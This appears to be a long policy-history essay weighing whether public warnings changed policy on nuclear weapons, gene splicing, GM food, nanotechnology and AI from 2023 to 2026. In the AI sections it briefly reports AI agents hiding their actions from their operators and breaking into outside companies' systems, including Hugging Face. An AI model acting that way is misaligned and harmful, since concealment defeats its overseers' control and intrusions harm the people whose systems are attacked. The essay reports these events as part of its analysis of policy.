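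Writers often say that *The Day After* changed Reagan's mind. He watched it at Camp David on 10 October 1983, six weeks before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). The political scientist Beth Fischer dates a reversal in his policy to January 1984, when he began to speak of common interests with the Soviet Union. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, she attributes the reversal to a fear of accidental war, brought on by several events in autumn 1983, including the film and the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner.

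The film seems to have played a small part in this. *Geneva to Moscow*, a history of the later summits, points out that a presidential directive had already made engagement with the Soviet Union one of three aims in January 1983, nine months before Reagan saw the film. The other two were containing the Soviet Union and encouraging change within it. The Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* traces his hatred of nuclear weapons to the 1940s. The claim that the film turned him against nuclear weapons therefore fails a hoop test, though it may still have made an existing fear more urgent.

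The diary gives little support even to the weaker claim. Gizmodo stresses that Reagan took the film as support for his existing policy, and in the October entry he went on to write that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent. On 18 November he wrote that George Shultz, his secretary of state, would appear on ABC after the broadcast to explain why the government should carry on as it was. The same day the defence secretary and the country's senior general briefed him on the plan for nuclear war, which he found sobering. He also wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to reassure them, but he did not connect that thought with the film.

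Carl Sagan's warning about nuclear winter also reached President Reagan, who mentioned it in a newspaper interview in February 1985 and recalled a 19th-century volcano that had brought snow in July. Congress had ordered the Pentagon to report on the theory. The report, published the next month, accepted that severe cooling was possible but concluded that the danger strengthened the case for deterrence and for Reagan's planned missile defences. Sagan wanted deep cuts in arsenals, but officials used his warning to support their own policy, much as Reagan had done with the film. Mikhail Gorbachev said years later that the research had influenced him, but a retired statesman's memory of his motives is weak evidence.

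### From the Berg letter to the 1976 guidelines

The biologists who warned about gene splicing had an easier task, because the people they wanted to stop were their colleagues and the agency they wanted to act funded their research. They also issued their warning after an official had asked for it. Scientists at a conference in 1973 wrote to the National Academy of Sciences about the hazards, and its president, Philip Handler, asked Paul Berg for advice. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg met seven other scientists in April 1974, and their letter appeared in *Science* that July.

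The letter asked colleagues to pause certain experiments, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee and write guidelines, and scientists to meet and assess the risks. All three requests were met. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as universally observed. TIME's *Doomsday* compared it to the physicists' attempt in 1939 to keep atomic research from the Germans. Within days of the letter, the British government set up its own inquiry under the botanist Lord Ashby, which is good independent evidence that the letter influenced officials.

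At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, about 150 scientists agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would require more secure laboratories, and scientists would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The NIH's new committee first met straight after the conference and spent a year turning these ideas into rules, which the NIH issued in June 1976. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) records that the rules included many of the Asilomar principles, as the organisers had intended.

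Genetic engineering is the strongest case among these four technologies of a warning that changed policy, because documents show the request leading to the committee, the conference and then the rule, and many of the same people took part throughout. Without the letter, the NIH would probably have written some rules eventually, since biologists were already worried in 1973, but it is much less likely that every laboratory would have stopped work first.

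Scientists also gave up little. The pause lasted about seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment, which they could expect to resume. Commercial efforts continued. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how the same experiment, which moved animal genes into bacteria, alarmed some scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs. Stanford University applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the moratorium. The guidelines bound only scientists with NIH money, and companies followed them voluntarily.

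### Why Congress did not legislate

The biologists soon lost control of the debate. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a televised meeting on whether to ban the research, which would have stopped it at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The city paused the riskier work for some months and then allowed it under local rules, and other towns passed their own rules. Two bills to regulate the research were before Congress by March 1977, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. Most people involved thought that some law was inevitable, but Congress passed none of the bills.

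Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the citizens' panel that advised Cambridge, wrote the standard history of the dispute, *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). Scientists, including some who had signed the Berg letter, lobbied hard against the bills, and the American Society for Microbiology organised much of the effort. New evidence also made the danger look smaller. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily be turned into an epidemic germ. Stanley Cohen of Stanford then reported that bacteria could combine genes from other species without human help. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored the toughest bill, gave it up that autumn. Legislators also disagreed on whether towns should be free to set stricter rules than Washington, and the guidelines gave them a reason not to legislate.

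Critics such as the historian Susan Wright argue that scientists overstated how reassuring the evidence was, and that the Falmouth participants were more cautious than the public summaries suggested. That may be fair, but the feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH relaxed its rules over the following years. Krimsky's more lasting criticism is that the scientists at Asilomar defined the problem as laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the engineering of human beings. By the time anyone else joined the discussion, the NIH had a working answer to the narrower question. Grace, who examined Asilomar as an attempt to reduce a risk early, describes the guidelines as the work of a group that was mostly scientists. Controlling the agenda helped the scientists get rules quickly, and probably also helped them avoid a law.

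### GM food in Britain and Europe

Three decisions shaped what happened to GM food in Britain after 1998: an agreement to delay commercial planting, the supermarkets' withdrawal of GM ingredients, and the European halt to new approvals. Prince Charles could have contributed to any of them.

The Prince's best claim to have influenced policy is the agreement to limit planting of GM crops. Farmers Weekly's *Prince launches attack on GM crops*, which covered his first article in June 1998, reported that the government was already split and that Michael Meacher, the environment minister, was believed to want a five-year moratorium. English Nature, the official conservation adviser, called for a shorter one in July. In October ministers announced that the industry had agreed to limit planting while researchers ran large farm trials, and the two sides extended the arrangement the following year.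 The Independent reported at the time that the Prince and Tony Blair had discussed GM food over lunch at Highgrove, the Prince's country house, in September 1998 and again in London the next spring.

The Prince had access to the prime minister a month before the decision, which most people who issue warnings lack. But Meacher and English Nature wanted the same outcome and worked on it full time. The main evidence that the Prince's influence was decisive comes from a 2014 BBC radio documentary. The Week's *Prince Charles 'lobbied Blair' on grammar schools and NHS* summarised press reports of the documentary as saying that he had helped to turn Blair against GM food. The Independent listed Meacher among the former ministers who spoke on the programme. Meacher, an ally of the Prince speaking some fifteen years later, recalled that the two had worked together to change Blair's mind.

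Blair's conduct doesn't suggest that the Prince persuaded him. When the Prince published his second article in June 1999, days after Blair had dismissed "hysteria" over GM food, The Independent reported that the government's strategists were panicking and that Meacher was privately delighted, but the policy did not change. In March 2004 Blair's government approved a GM maize for commercial growing, which the manufacturer then withdrew, citing the conditions attached. After the Prince gave another warning in 2008, edie reported that the environment minister had thanked him for raising the issue and said that crop trials would go on.

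The Prince's influence on the supermarkets is easier to judge. Iceland announced that it would drop GM ingredients in April 1998, two months before his first article, and most of the larger chains followed by the end of April 1999, a month before his second. His first article may have been one of many influences on those chains, but the newspaper campaigns of February 1999 came much closer in time to their decision. Of the three decisions, this was the only one that came about mainly through public pressure. The chains were responding to shoppers, and manufacturers removed GM ingredients from most British own-label food without any change in the law.

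In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block all new GM approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Seven other governments made a milder declaration. Britain signed neither, and a warning that mattered mainly there is a poor explanation for a halt that its ministers did not support. Campaigns in their own countries pushed the governments that signed towards a halt, while American lobbying pushed against it. The Los Angeles Times' *Prince Charles to Tony Blair*, an opinion column from March 1999, says that the French and Irish prime ministers had given in to Bill Clinton and Al Gore over GM maize by July 1998. France still signed the stronger declaration a year later. The halt lasted until 2004, by which time the EU had passed the labelling and tracing rules that the five governments had asked for.

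People close to the dispute disagree about how much the Prince mattered. The Western Producer's *Royalty hurts GM cause* (2002) quotes Julian Kinderlerer, a biotechnology specialist at Sheffield, who called the Prince's 1998 article the catalyst for the British outcry. spiked's *…Prince Charles?* (2007) argues that he was "pushing at an open door" and that blaming him excuses the real decision-makers. The dates fit spiked's account better. The Prince gave Meacher a prominent supporter and embarrassed Blair, but none of the three decisions clearly depended on him.

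### Nanotechnology: two studies and some labels

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. The headlines about grey goo had appeared about six weeks earlier, so the Prince's warning passes the hoop test of coming early enough that it could have influenced the decision. Other explanations are possible, because the ETC Group had published its critical study in January and ministers who had just been through the GM dispute had good reason to look at the next technology early. Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, is also unlikely to have acted out of deference to the Prince. GMWatch's *Lord Sainsbury tells Prince Charlie* reproduces an interview in which he said that members of the royal family should be very careful about political issues.

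The inquiry reported in July 2004 and gave little space to self-copying machines, because it saw no realistic prospect of anyone building them in the foreseeable future. It was concerned about free nanoparticles, tiny particles that might harm people who breathed them in or might get into soil and water. It recommended that regulators treat a substance in nanoparticle form as a new chemical, that factories avoid releasing the particles until scientists knew more, and that manufacturers list them on product labels. The Prince had raised similar concerns in his newspaper article that month, but the inquiry was nearly complete by then, so he can't have given it the ideas. Both were probably drawing on the same critics.

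The government accepted much of the report in principle but did not fund the research programme it called for. A European regulation of 2009 required cosmetics companies to notify regulators of most nanomaterials and list them on the label, and another in 2011 required labelling of nanomaterials in food ingredients. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency began in 2017 to require companies to report basic information about nanoscale chemicals. These measures came six or more years after the warnings of 2003, and nobody seems to have traced a causal link between them. In the meantime, experts and regulators had gathered their own evidence on the particles.

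In 2000 Bill Joy proposed that humanity give up some lines of research altogether. US Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which President George W. Bush signed that December, did the opposite by authorising about $3.7 billion for research over four years. An earlier Senate version had warned that the country risked falling behind Japan, South Korea and Europe. But Congress also ordered two one-off studies that took up some of Joy's fears. One was to examine whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, could be used for manufacturing. The other was to consider the responsible development of nanotechnology. In the text reproduced by the National Academies, its list of topics begins with self-replicating machines and their release into nature, and also includes the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial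 intelligence.

Legislators probably would not have asked about self-replicating machines if nobody had warned about them. Joy was not the only person to do so. The engineer Eric Drexler had described the danger in 1986, and *Prey* had come out the year before the Act. The warnings led to a paragraph in a funding bill. The committee reported in 2006 that it could not predict how far such manufacturing might eventually go and suggested experiments to find out, but no restriction followed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, the Act's spending authorisations ended in 2008 and later bills to renew it failed.

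### The cases compared

The last column of the table is a judgement of how well the evidence links the warning to the outcome, not of how important the outcome was.

| Case | Messenger | Request | Outcome | Main route | Evidence that the warning mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Manhattan Project scientists | Civilian control and free research | Civilian commission, but strict secrecy | Officials and Congress, helped by civic groups | Strong |
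| International control, 1944–48 | Bohr, Franck, Oppenheimer, Einstein | World authority over atomic energy | American proposal, no agreement | Officials | Strong for the proposal |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Pauling and other scientists, peace groups | End to all tests | Ban on all but underground tests | Both, plus contacts between scientists | Moderate for the terms, weak for the timing |
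| Nuclear freeze, 1981–83 | Peace groups | Halt to testing, building and deployment | No freeze; earlier arms talks | Voters and Congress | Moderate |
| *The Day After* and nuclear winter, 1983–85 | ABC, Sagan | Less reliance on nuclear weapons | No identifiable change | The president directly | Weak |
| Gene splicing, 1974–76 | Berg and colleagues | Short pause and NIH guidelines | Both | Officials and fellow scientists | Very strong |
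| GM food, 1998–99 | Prince Charles, Pusztai, campaigners | Halt to GM crops and food | Delayed planting, supermarket withdrawals, European halt | Shoppers for food, officials for crops | Weak for the Prince, strong for campaigners and newspapers |
| Nanotechnology in Britain, 2003–04 | Prince Charles, ETC Group | Testing and oversight | Inquiry; EU labelling rules years later | Officials | Moderate for the inquiry, weak for the rules |
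| Nanotechnology in the United States, 2000–03 | Joy | Give up dangerous research | Research funding and two studies | Legislators | Moderate for the studies |

Berg's guidelines and the civilian commission were the clearest successes. In both cases, people asked an identifiable body for something it could do quickly, and they had allies there. Handler and the NIH wanted advice on gene splicing. McMahon wanted a bill, and Eisenhower did not want the Army to run atomic research. The requests for a freeze, a world authority and an end to whole fields of research got at most a concession. Allies in one government were not enough to secure international control, which needed the agreement of two.

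The pattern is weaker than it looks. Narrow requests are usually easy to grant, and officials may grant them because they were already inclined to, as Handler's invitation to Berg suggests. The European halt was sweeping, but it happened because five governments could block approvals without persuading the rest. The number of people who have to agree may therefore matter more than the size of the request. These episodes are also well known. Historians have written much less about scientists whose modest requests to friendly officials failed, and a few dozen such cases would change the comparison.

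## Tracing policy: artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

Two of the leaders who acted on AI in 2023 quoted the extinction statement in major speeches, so there is clearer evidence of what influenced them than there is for Truman or Khrushchev. A warning can lead to comments from politicians, bills, binding government rules, or changes in a company's plans. Since 2023 the warnings have drawn many more comments and bills than binding rules.

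### Britain's summit and institute

On 29 March 2023, the day Fortune covered the pause letter, the British government published its plans for AI, which included no new law or regulator. By November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and announced an AI Safety Institute to test the most powerful models.

Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on 24 May, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. When the extinction statement came out six days later, Sunak assured the public that the government was looking at the matter carefully. He announced the summit the following week. On 26 October he quoted the extinction statement in the speech announcing the institute, which is about as direct as public evidence of influence gets. But all three executives had also signed the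 statement, so their earlier private meeting with him may have mattered more than the public warning.

The institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had announced on 13 March, before either warning, to give Britain its own capability in large AI models. The warnings probably helped to turn the taskforce towards safety. In June the government chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. He had called in the *Financial Times* that April for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI".

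Sunak accepted the warnings but not the pause, and said in the October speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate". At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but did not commit to any particular rule. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and moved its focus towards crime and national security, though it still tests models.

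### Washington and Brussels in 2023

The extinction statement could not have caused the first Senate hearing, because Altman testified to Senator Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the statement. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had also said in April that he was working on a plan for AI. The pause letter came early enough to influence both senators, but at the hearing Blumenthal rejected its central request because scientists elsewhere would not pause. That September he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a federal licensing body. Schumer held nine private forums, one of them partly about "doomsday scenarios". In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a plan whose largest specific request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research. Much as with nanotechnology in 2003, the plan addressed the warnings but was mostly about funding. Congress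 passed no law on catastrophic risk.

People laughed at a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023 when a reporter asked about a prediction that AI would kill everyone on Earth. Seven months later, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order's definition of a dangerous model covered models that could evade human control through deception. That fear had long been central to warnings about extinction, so those warnings probably influenced the definition.

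The rest of the order had other origins. The administration had published principles for protecting people from AI in October 2022, and much of the order was about jobs, privacy and discrimination. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. The story resembles the one about Reagan and *The Day After*, but the film can't have prompted the White House to start negotiating safety commitments with the companies, because those talks began before its release in July 2023. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

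The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. National governments had added some by December 2022, so the pause letter of March 2023 can't be the reason the Act covers these models, though it may have contributed to how strict the rules became. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the Act, replied to the letter. They shared some of its concerns, found parts of it alarmist, and promised rules tailored to the most powerful models. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in September.

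France, Germany and Italy tried that November to replace binding rules with codes of conduct, partly to protect European AI companies. The December deal kept the binding rules and added stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". The obligations took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The April 2023 reply shows that the letter had reached the people writing the law. But by then ChatGPT was in everyday use, and legislators could see for themselves that a law without rules for such models would be out of date.

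### After the Statement on Superintelligence

The October 2025 signatories wanted a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. No government adopted one. US federal policy moved in the opposite direction when Trump ordered the Justice Department on 11 December to challenge state AI laws.

Two states passed laws on the most powerful models around that time, but both bills predated the statement. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed one on 29 September 2025, three weeks before the statement came out. New York's legislature passed Alex Bores's bill in June, and the governor signed it in December.

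The Californian law also shows how little famous supporters could do for a stricter bill. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and more than a hundred people from the film industry backed a bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. The law he signed a year later requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The campaign may have kept the issue under discussion, but the bill that became law demanded less of developers. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face have since cited the law.

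By December 2025, more than 100 British MPs and members of the House of Lords had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI had been recruiting them one at a time since before the statement, so its lobbying is a likelier cause of their support than the statement.

The proposal closest to the statement's ban is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced eleven months later. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) does not mention the statement. Sanders based his argument on what the companies' leaders were saying, and told reporters that it was irresponsible to let them continue if they admitted they were losing control. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, then published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and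 Sanders spoke at a Washington conference called the Pro-Human Assembly a week before he released the bill. This looser connection is at most weak evidence that the statement influenced the bill.

The bill is also broader than what the signatories asked for. It would pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans. OpenAI's agents had hidden their actions from their operators that summer, so a strict regulator might decide that the ban covered some existing systems.

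### The July letter

That July, AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research if necessary. They argued that no company or country would slow down alone while its competitors carried on. John Schulman, one of the signatories, hoped companies would start designing such tools without waiting for the government.

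ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a call for a slowdown and connected it with OpenAI's security incident. The letter mentions neither the incident nor an immediate slowdown. Readers therefore saw a stronger demand than the one the staff had signed, as they had in coverage of Prince Charles and grey goo.

The letter's clearest effect was on vocabulary. In September Amodei published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and at the end of the month Altman said on television that OpenAI was "pacing our progress". By December one draft bill included limits on how fast a company could increase its models' abilities. Similar language is weak evidence of agreement on policy, but it suggests that the staff had given executives and legislators a way to talk about slowing down without promising to stop.

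The American government did not accept the staff's request as made. During President Xi Jinping's visit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which would be useful in an emergency but would not slow AI development. Trump said afterwards that he had not wanted to do anything, because the United States was ahead.

### Coxon and Congress

Several politicians reacted to Jacob Coxon's resignation within two days, though none of their comments committed a government to anything. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning development of "out-of-control" models. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, said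 that protecting people against such risks was among the defining political questions of the time, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so it was not a response to him (Hajdari 2026, *'A gamble with our lives'*). He may have helped them afterwards, since they did not release the text until the 23rd. By then they had endorsements from current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, nevertheless thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured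 approach".

Several other bills existed before Coxon spoke. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, writes that the warnings had "breathed new life into existing bipartisan proposals", such as one requiring an off switch in AI systems. A year earlier, Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. They pressed for a vote on it in the week after Coxon's resignation, but the reason they gave congressional leaders was that "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked into public websites.

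The timing seems to favour Coxon over the break-ins as the cause of this activity, because the news of OpenAI's agents was already weeks old when the activity began. But Congress is usually away in August and returns after Labor Day, which fell on 7 September in 2026, the day before he resigned. Some of the activity would probably have happened that week anyway.

Congress had little time to respond to the attention. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three Senate bills in mid-September, none with a vote scheduled. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections.

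No one could have told from Cruz's initial alarm at the danger how he would act on a particular bill. By 29 September his talks on a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had stalled. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was frustrated by the delay. The same day Senator Mark Warner of Virginia tried to pass a different AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner's office said Cruz was the one who objected. Cruz may have preferred his own bill to Warner's.

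### Trump and the White House accord

Trump's response changed more than Cruz's, at least on paper. On 14 September he wrote on social media that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX". On 29 September he signed a joint commitment with Musk, OpenAI's president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies' main promises were internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

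Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the companies were already doing some of what it covers, or had promised to. Earlier the same day, Trump had said that he would never "stifle the growth" of the technology. He also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so calls for Washington to ban superintelligence now use the government's name for the whole technology.

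The warnings plausibly helped bring about the accord. Two months of news about the break-ins had not changed Trump's mind by 14 September, but two weeks later he met the executives who had been asking for restraint. Duball credits both the security incidents and the developers' calls for a slower pace. The coming election may also have played a part, since the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI and Trump also used it to promise cheaper energy to communities near data centres.

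The accord later gained some force. In early October Trump created a four-member Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026). By December that body had given leading developers until the end of the year to hire outside auditors.

### The bills in December

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and several new AI proposals followed. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the party's new focus. None of the main proposals had become law by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

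Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, so the government's actions had gone well beyond its public statements. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow officials to limit the pace of development.

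The SAFE draft is the closest that legislators have come to the request in the July letter. It also resembles Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the essay's five principles, which include embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. The published essay is unlikely to have inspired the draft, because the two came out in the same week. They may share earlier sources, or Anthropic may have spoken to the draft's sponsors.

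SAFE is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. In September Trahan was promoting her bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, but by December he was not formally backing the revised version. Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call the three bills an "immensely positive sign", a judgement that reflects their support for regulation. Still, legislators had moved from general concern to detailed proposals in about three months.

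### Petitions

By September, petition organisers had also gathered millions of supporters, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026), which included a warning from Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's chief executive. Such numbers are not directly comparable with Linus Pauling's 9,235 signatures, which all came from scientists and took far more effort to collect than signatures on an online form.

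In Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), a petition supporting the Pro-Human AI Declaration, the organisers promise to deliver the declaration to policymakers and company executives, which they say will give "brave lawmakers a political mandate". The form asks for a name, an email address and a country, and anyone aged 16 or over can sign, so a member of Congress who receives the list can't tell which signatories live in her district or are old enough to vote.

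If two million people signed a petition and a quarter of them lived in the United States, an even spread would put about 1,150 signers in each of the 435 House districts, which have roughly 760,000 residents each. A legislator would notice 1,150 constituents who telephoned her office, but she has less reason to notice names without addresses. Legislators said they acted in September because of the break-ins and the statements of people inside the companies. The petitions may have made them more confident that voters would approve, but they already knew that from polls.

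### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as part of a sequel to Amodei's September essay. No law required the delay, which is the closest thing to a pause that has followed any of the AI warnings. The signatories of the 2023 letter had wanted every laboratory to pause for six months.

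*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that he wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. He said that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". If we take him at his word, no newly discovered emergency caused the delay, but he may still have drawn a more general lesson from the summer, when Anthropic's own models had broken into outside systems.

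Coxon's criticism may also have contributed. He had said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race, and a delay that competitors did not match directly addressed this. But Amodei had been calling for a slower pace for months, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason to look careful. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) put safety in its headline. Outsiders cannot check whether the training would otherwise have started in November.

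Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay hurts Anthropic, but it probably slows AI as a whole by much less, because competitors can keep working. As in Paul Berg's pause of 1974, the people giving the warning controlled some of the work they were worried about, but Amodei, unlike Berg, could not get his rivals to stop too.

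### Data centres

Limits on data centres are the clearest case of AI policy changing with little help from famous people. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. It had counted $98 billion worth of blocked or delayed projects in the second quarter of 2025. Both periods came before Coxon's resignation and the July letter, and the earlier one came before the Statement on Superintelligence too.

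These totals overstate how much construction opponents prevented, because they combine cancelled projects with postponed ones and a developer may build elsewhere. Politicians with power over the industry also changed their positions. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had welcomed data centres to their states, but over the summer of 2026 both moved to pause or restrict them.

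Residents objected mainly to electricity prices, water use and noise. They could complain to a county board that could refuse permission and whose members needed their votes. Campaigners against superintelligence need majorities in Congress, a president's signature and probably the agreement of China. The number of people who had to agree mattered in the nuclear and GM cases, and it probably explains much of the difference here.

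Some well-known people joined in. Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, but local campaigns were already stopping projects by then. Warnings about AI may also have made people less willing to live near its infrastructure. The Annenberg panel gives little support for this, since opposition to data centres rose over the first half of 2026 while pessimism about AI did not.

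When towns refuse planning permission for data centres, they at most slow AI down by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, and Trump suggested that the buildings would go overseas or elsewhere. These refusals are not victories for the people who warned about extinction, because they do not require anyone to test a model.

### Did warnings or events change policy?

The table lists the main outcomes, with the same kind of judgement in the last column as for the earlier technologies.

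| Outcome | Kind | Position in early December 2026 | Evidence that warnings mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Government body | Renamed, still testing models | Strong for its purpose |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Binding order | Revoked in January 2025 | Moderate for some terms |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Law | In force | Moderate for their strictness |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Not passed | Weak for the 2025 statement; Coxon came too late |
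| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary promise | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December | Moderate |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER | Two bills and a draft | Not passed | Moderate for the limits on pace |
| Anthropic's training delay | Company decision | Due to end in January | Moderate |
| Limits on data centres | State and local decisions | Projects blocked or delayed | Very weak |

The best argument that the warnings influenced policy is that officials adopted ideas they probably would not have reached alone. People who used ChatGPT in early 2023 could see that it might spread false information or take over some office work, but nothing in the product suggested human extinction. Sunak and von der Leyen got that idea from the people who warned about it, and Sunak built an institute partly to study it. Likewise, a break-in by AI agents is an obvious reason to improve security,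 but limiting how fast AI can improve itself requires a further argument, which Coxon, Amodei and the staff who signed the July letter supplied.

The best argument against crediting the warnings is that similar ones had produced much less when nothing else was happening. Musk and Hawking warned in 2014 without any comparable political response. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic with a similar message seven months before Coxon, but senators were not as quick to agree with him. Governments became interested in 2023 because hundreds of millions of people were hearing about or using a new product, and in 2026 because AI agents had attacked real companies. Coxon himself wrote that incidents like the one at Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies "more viable". On this view, famous people mostly provided quotations for a debate that events had started, while insiders such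 as Altman and Amodei attended the meetings with presidents and prime ministers where the terms took shape.

The second argument is stronger on timing and the first is stronger on content, as with the 1963 test ban. The September 2026 accord is a partial exception, because Trump acted soon after the executives spoke, when the break-ins were no longer recent news. But its terms were mostly promises that the companies were content to make.
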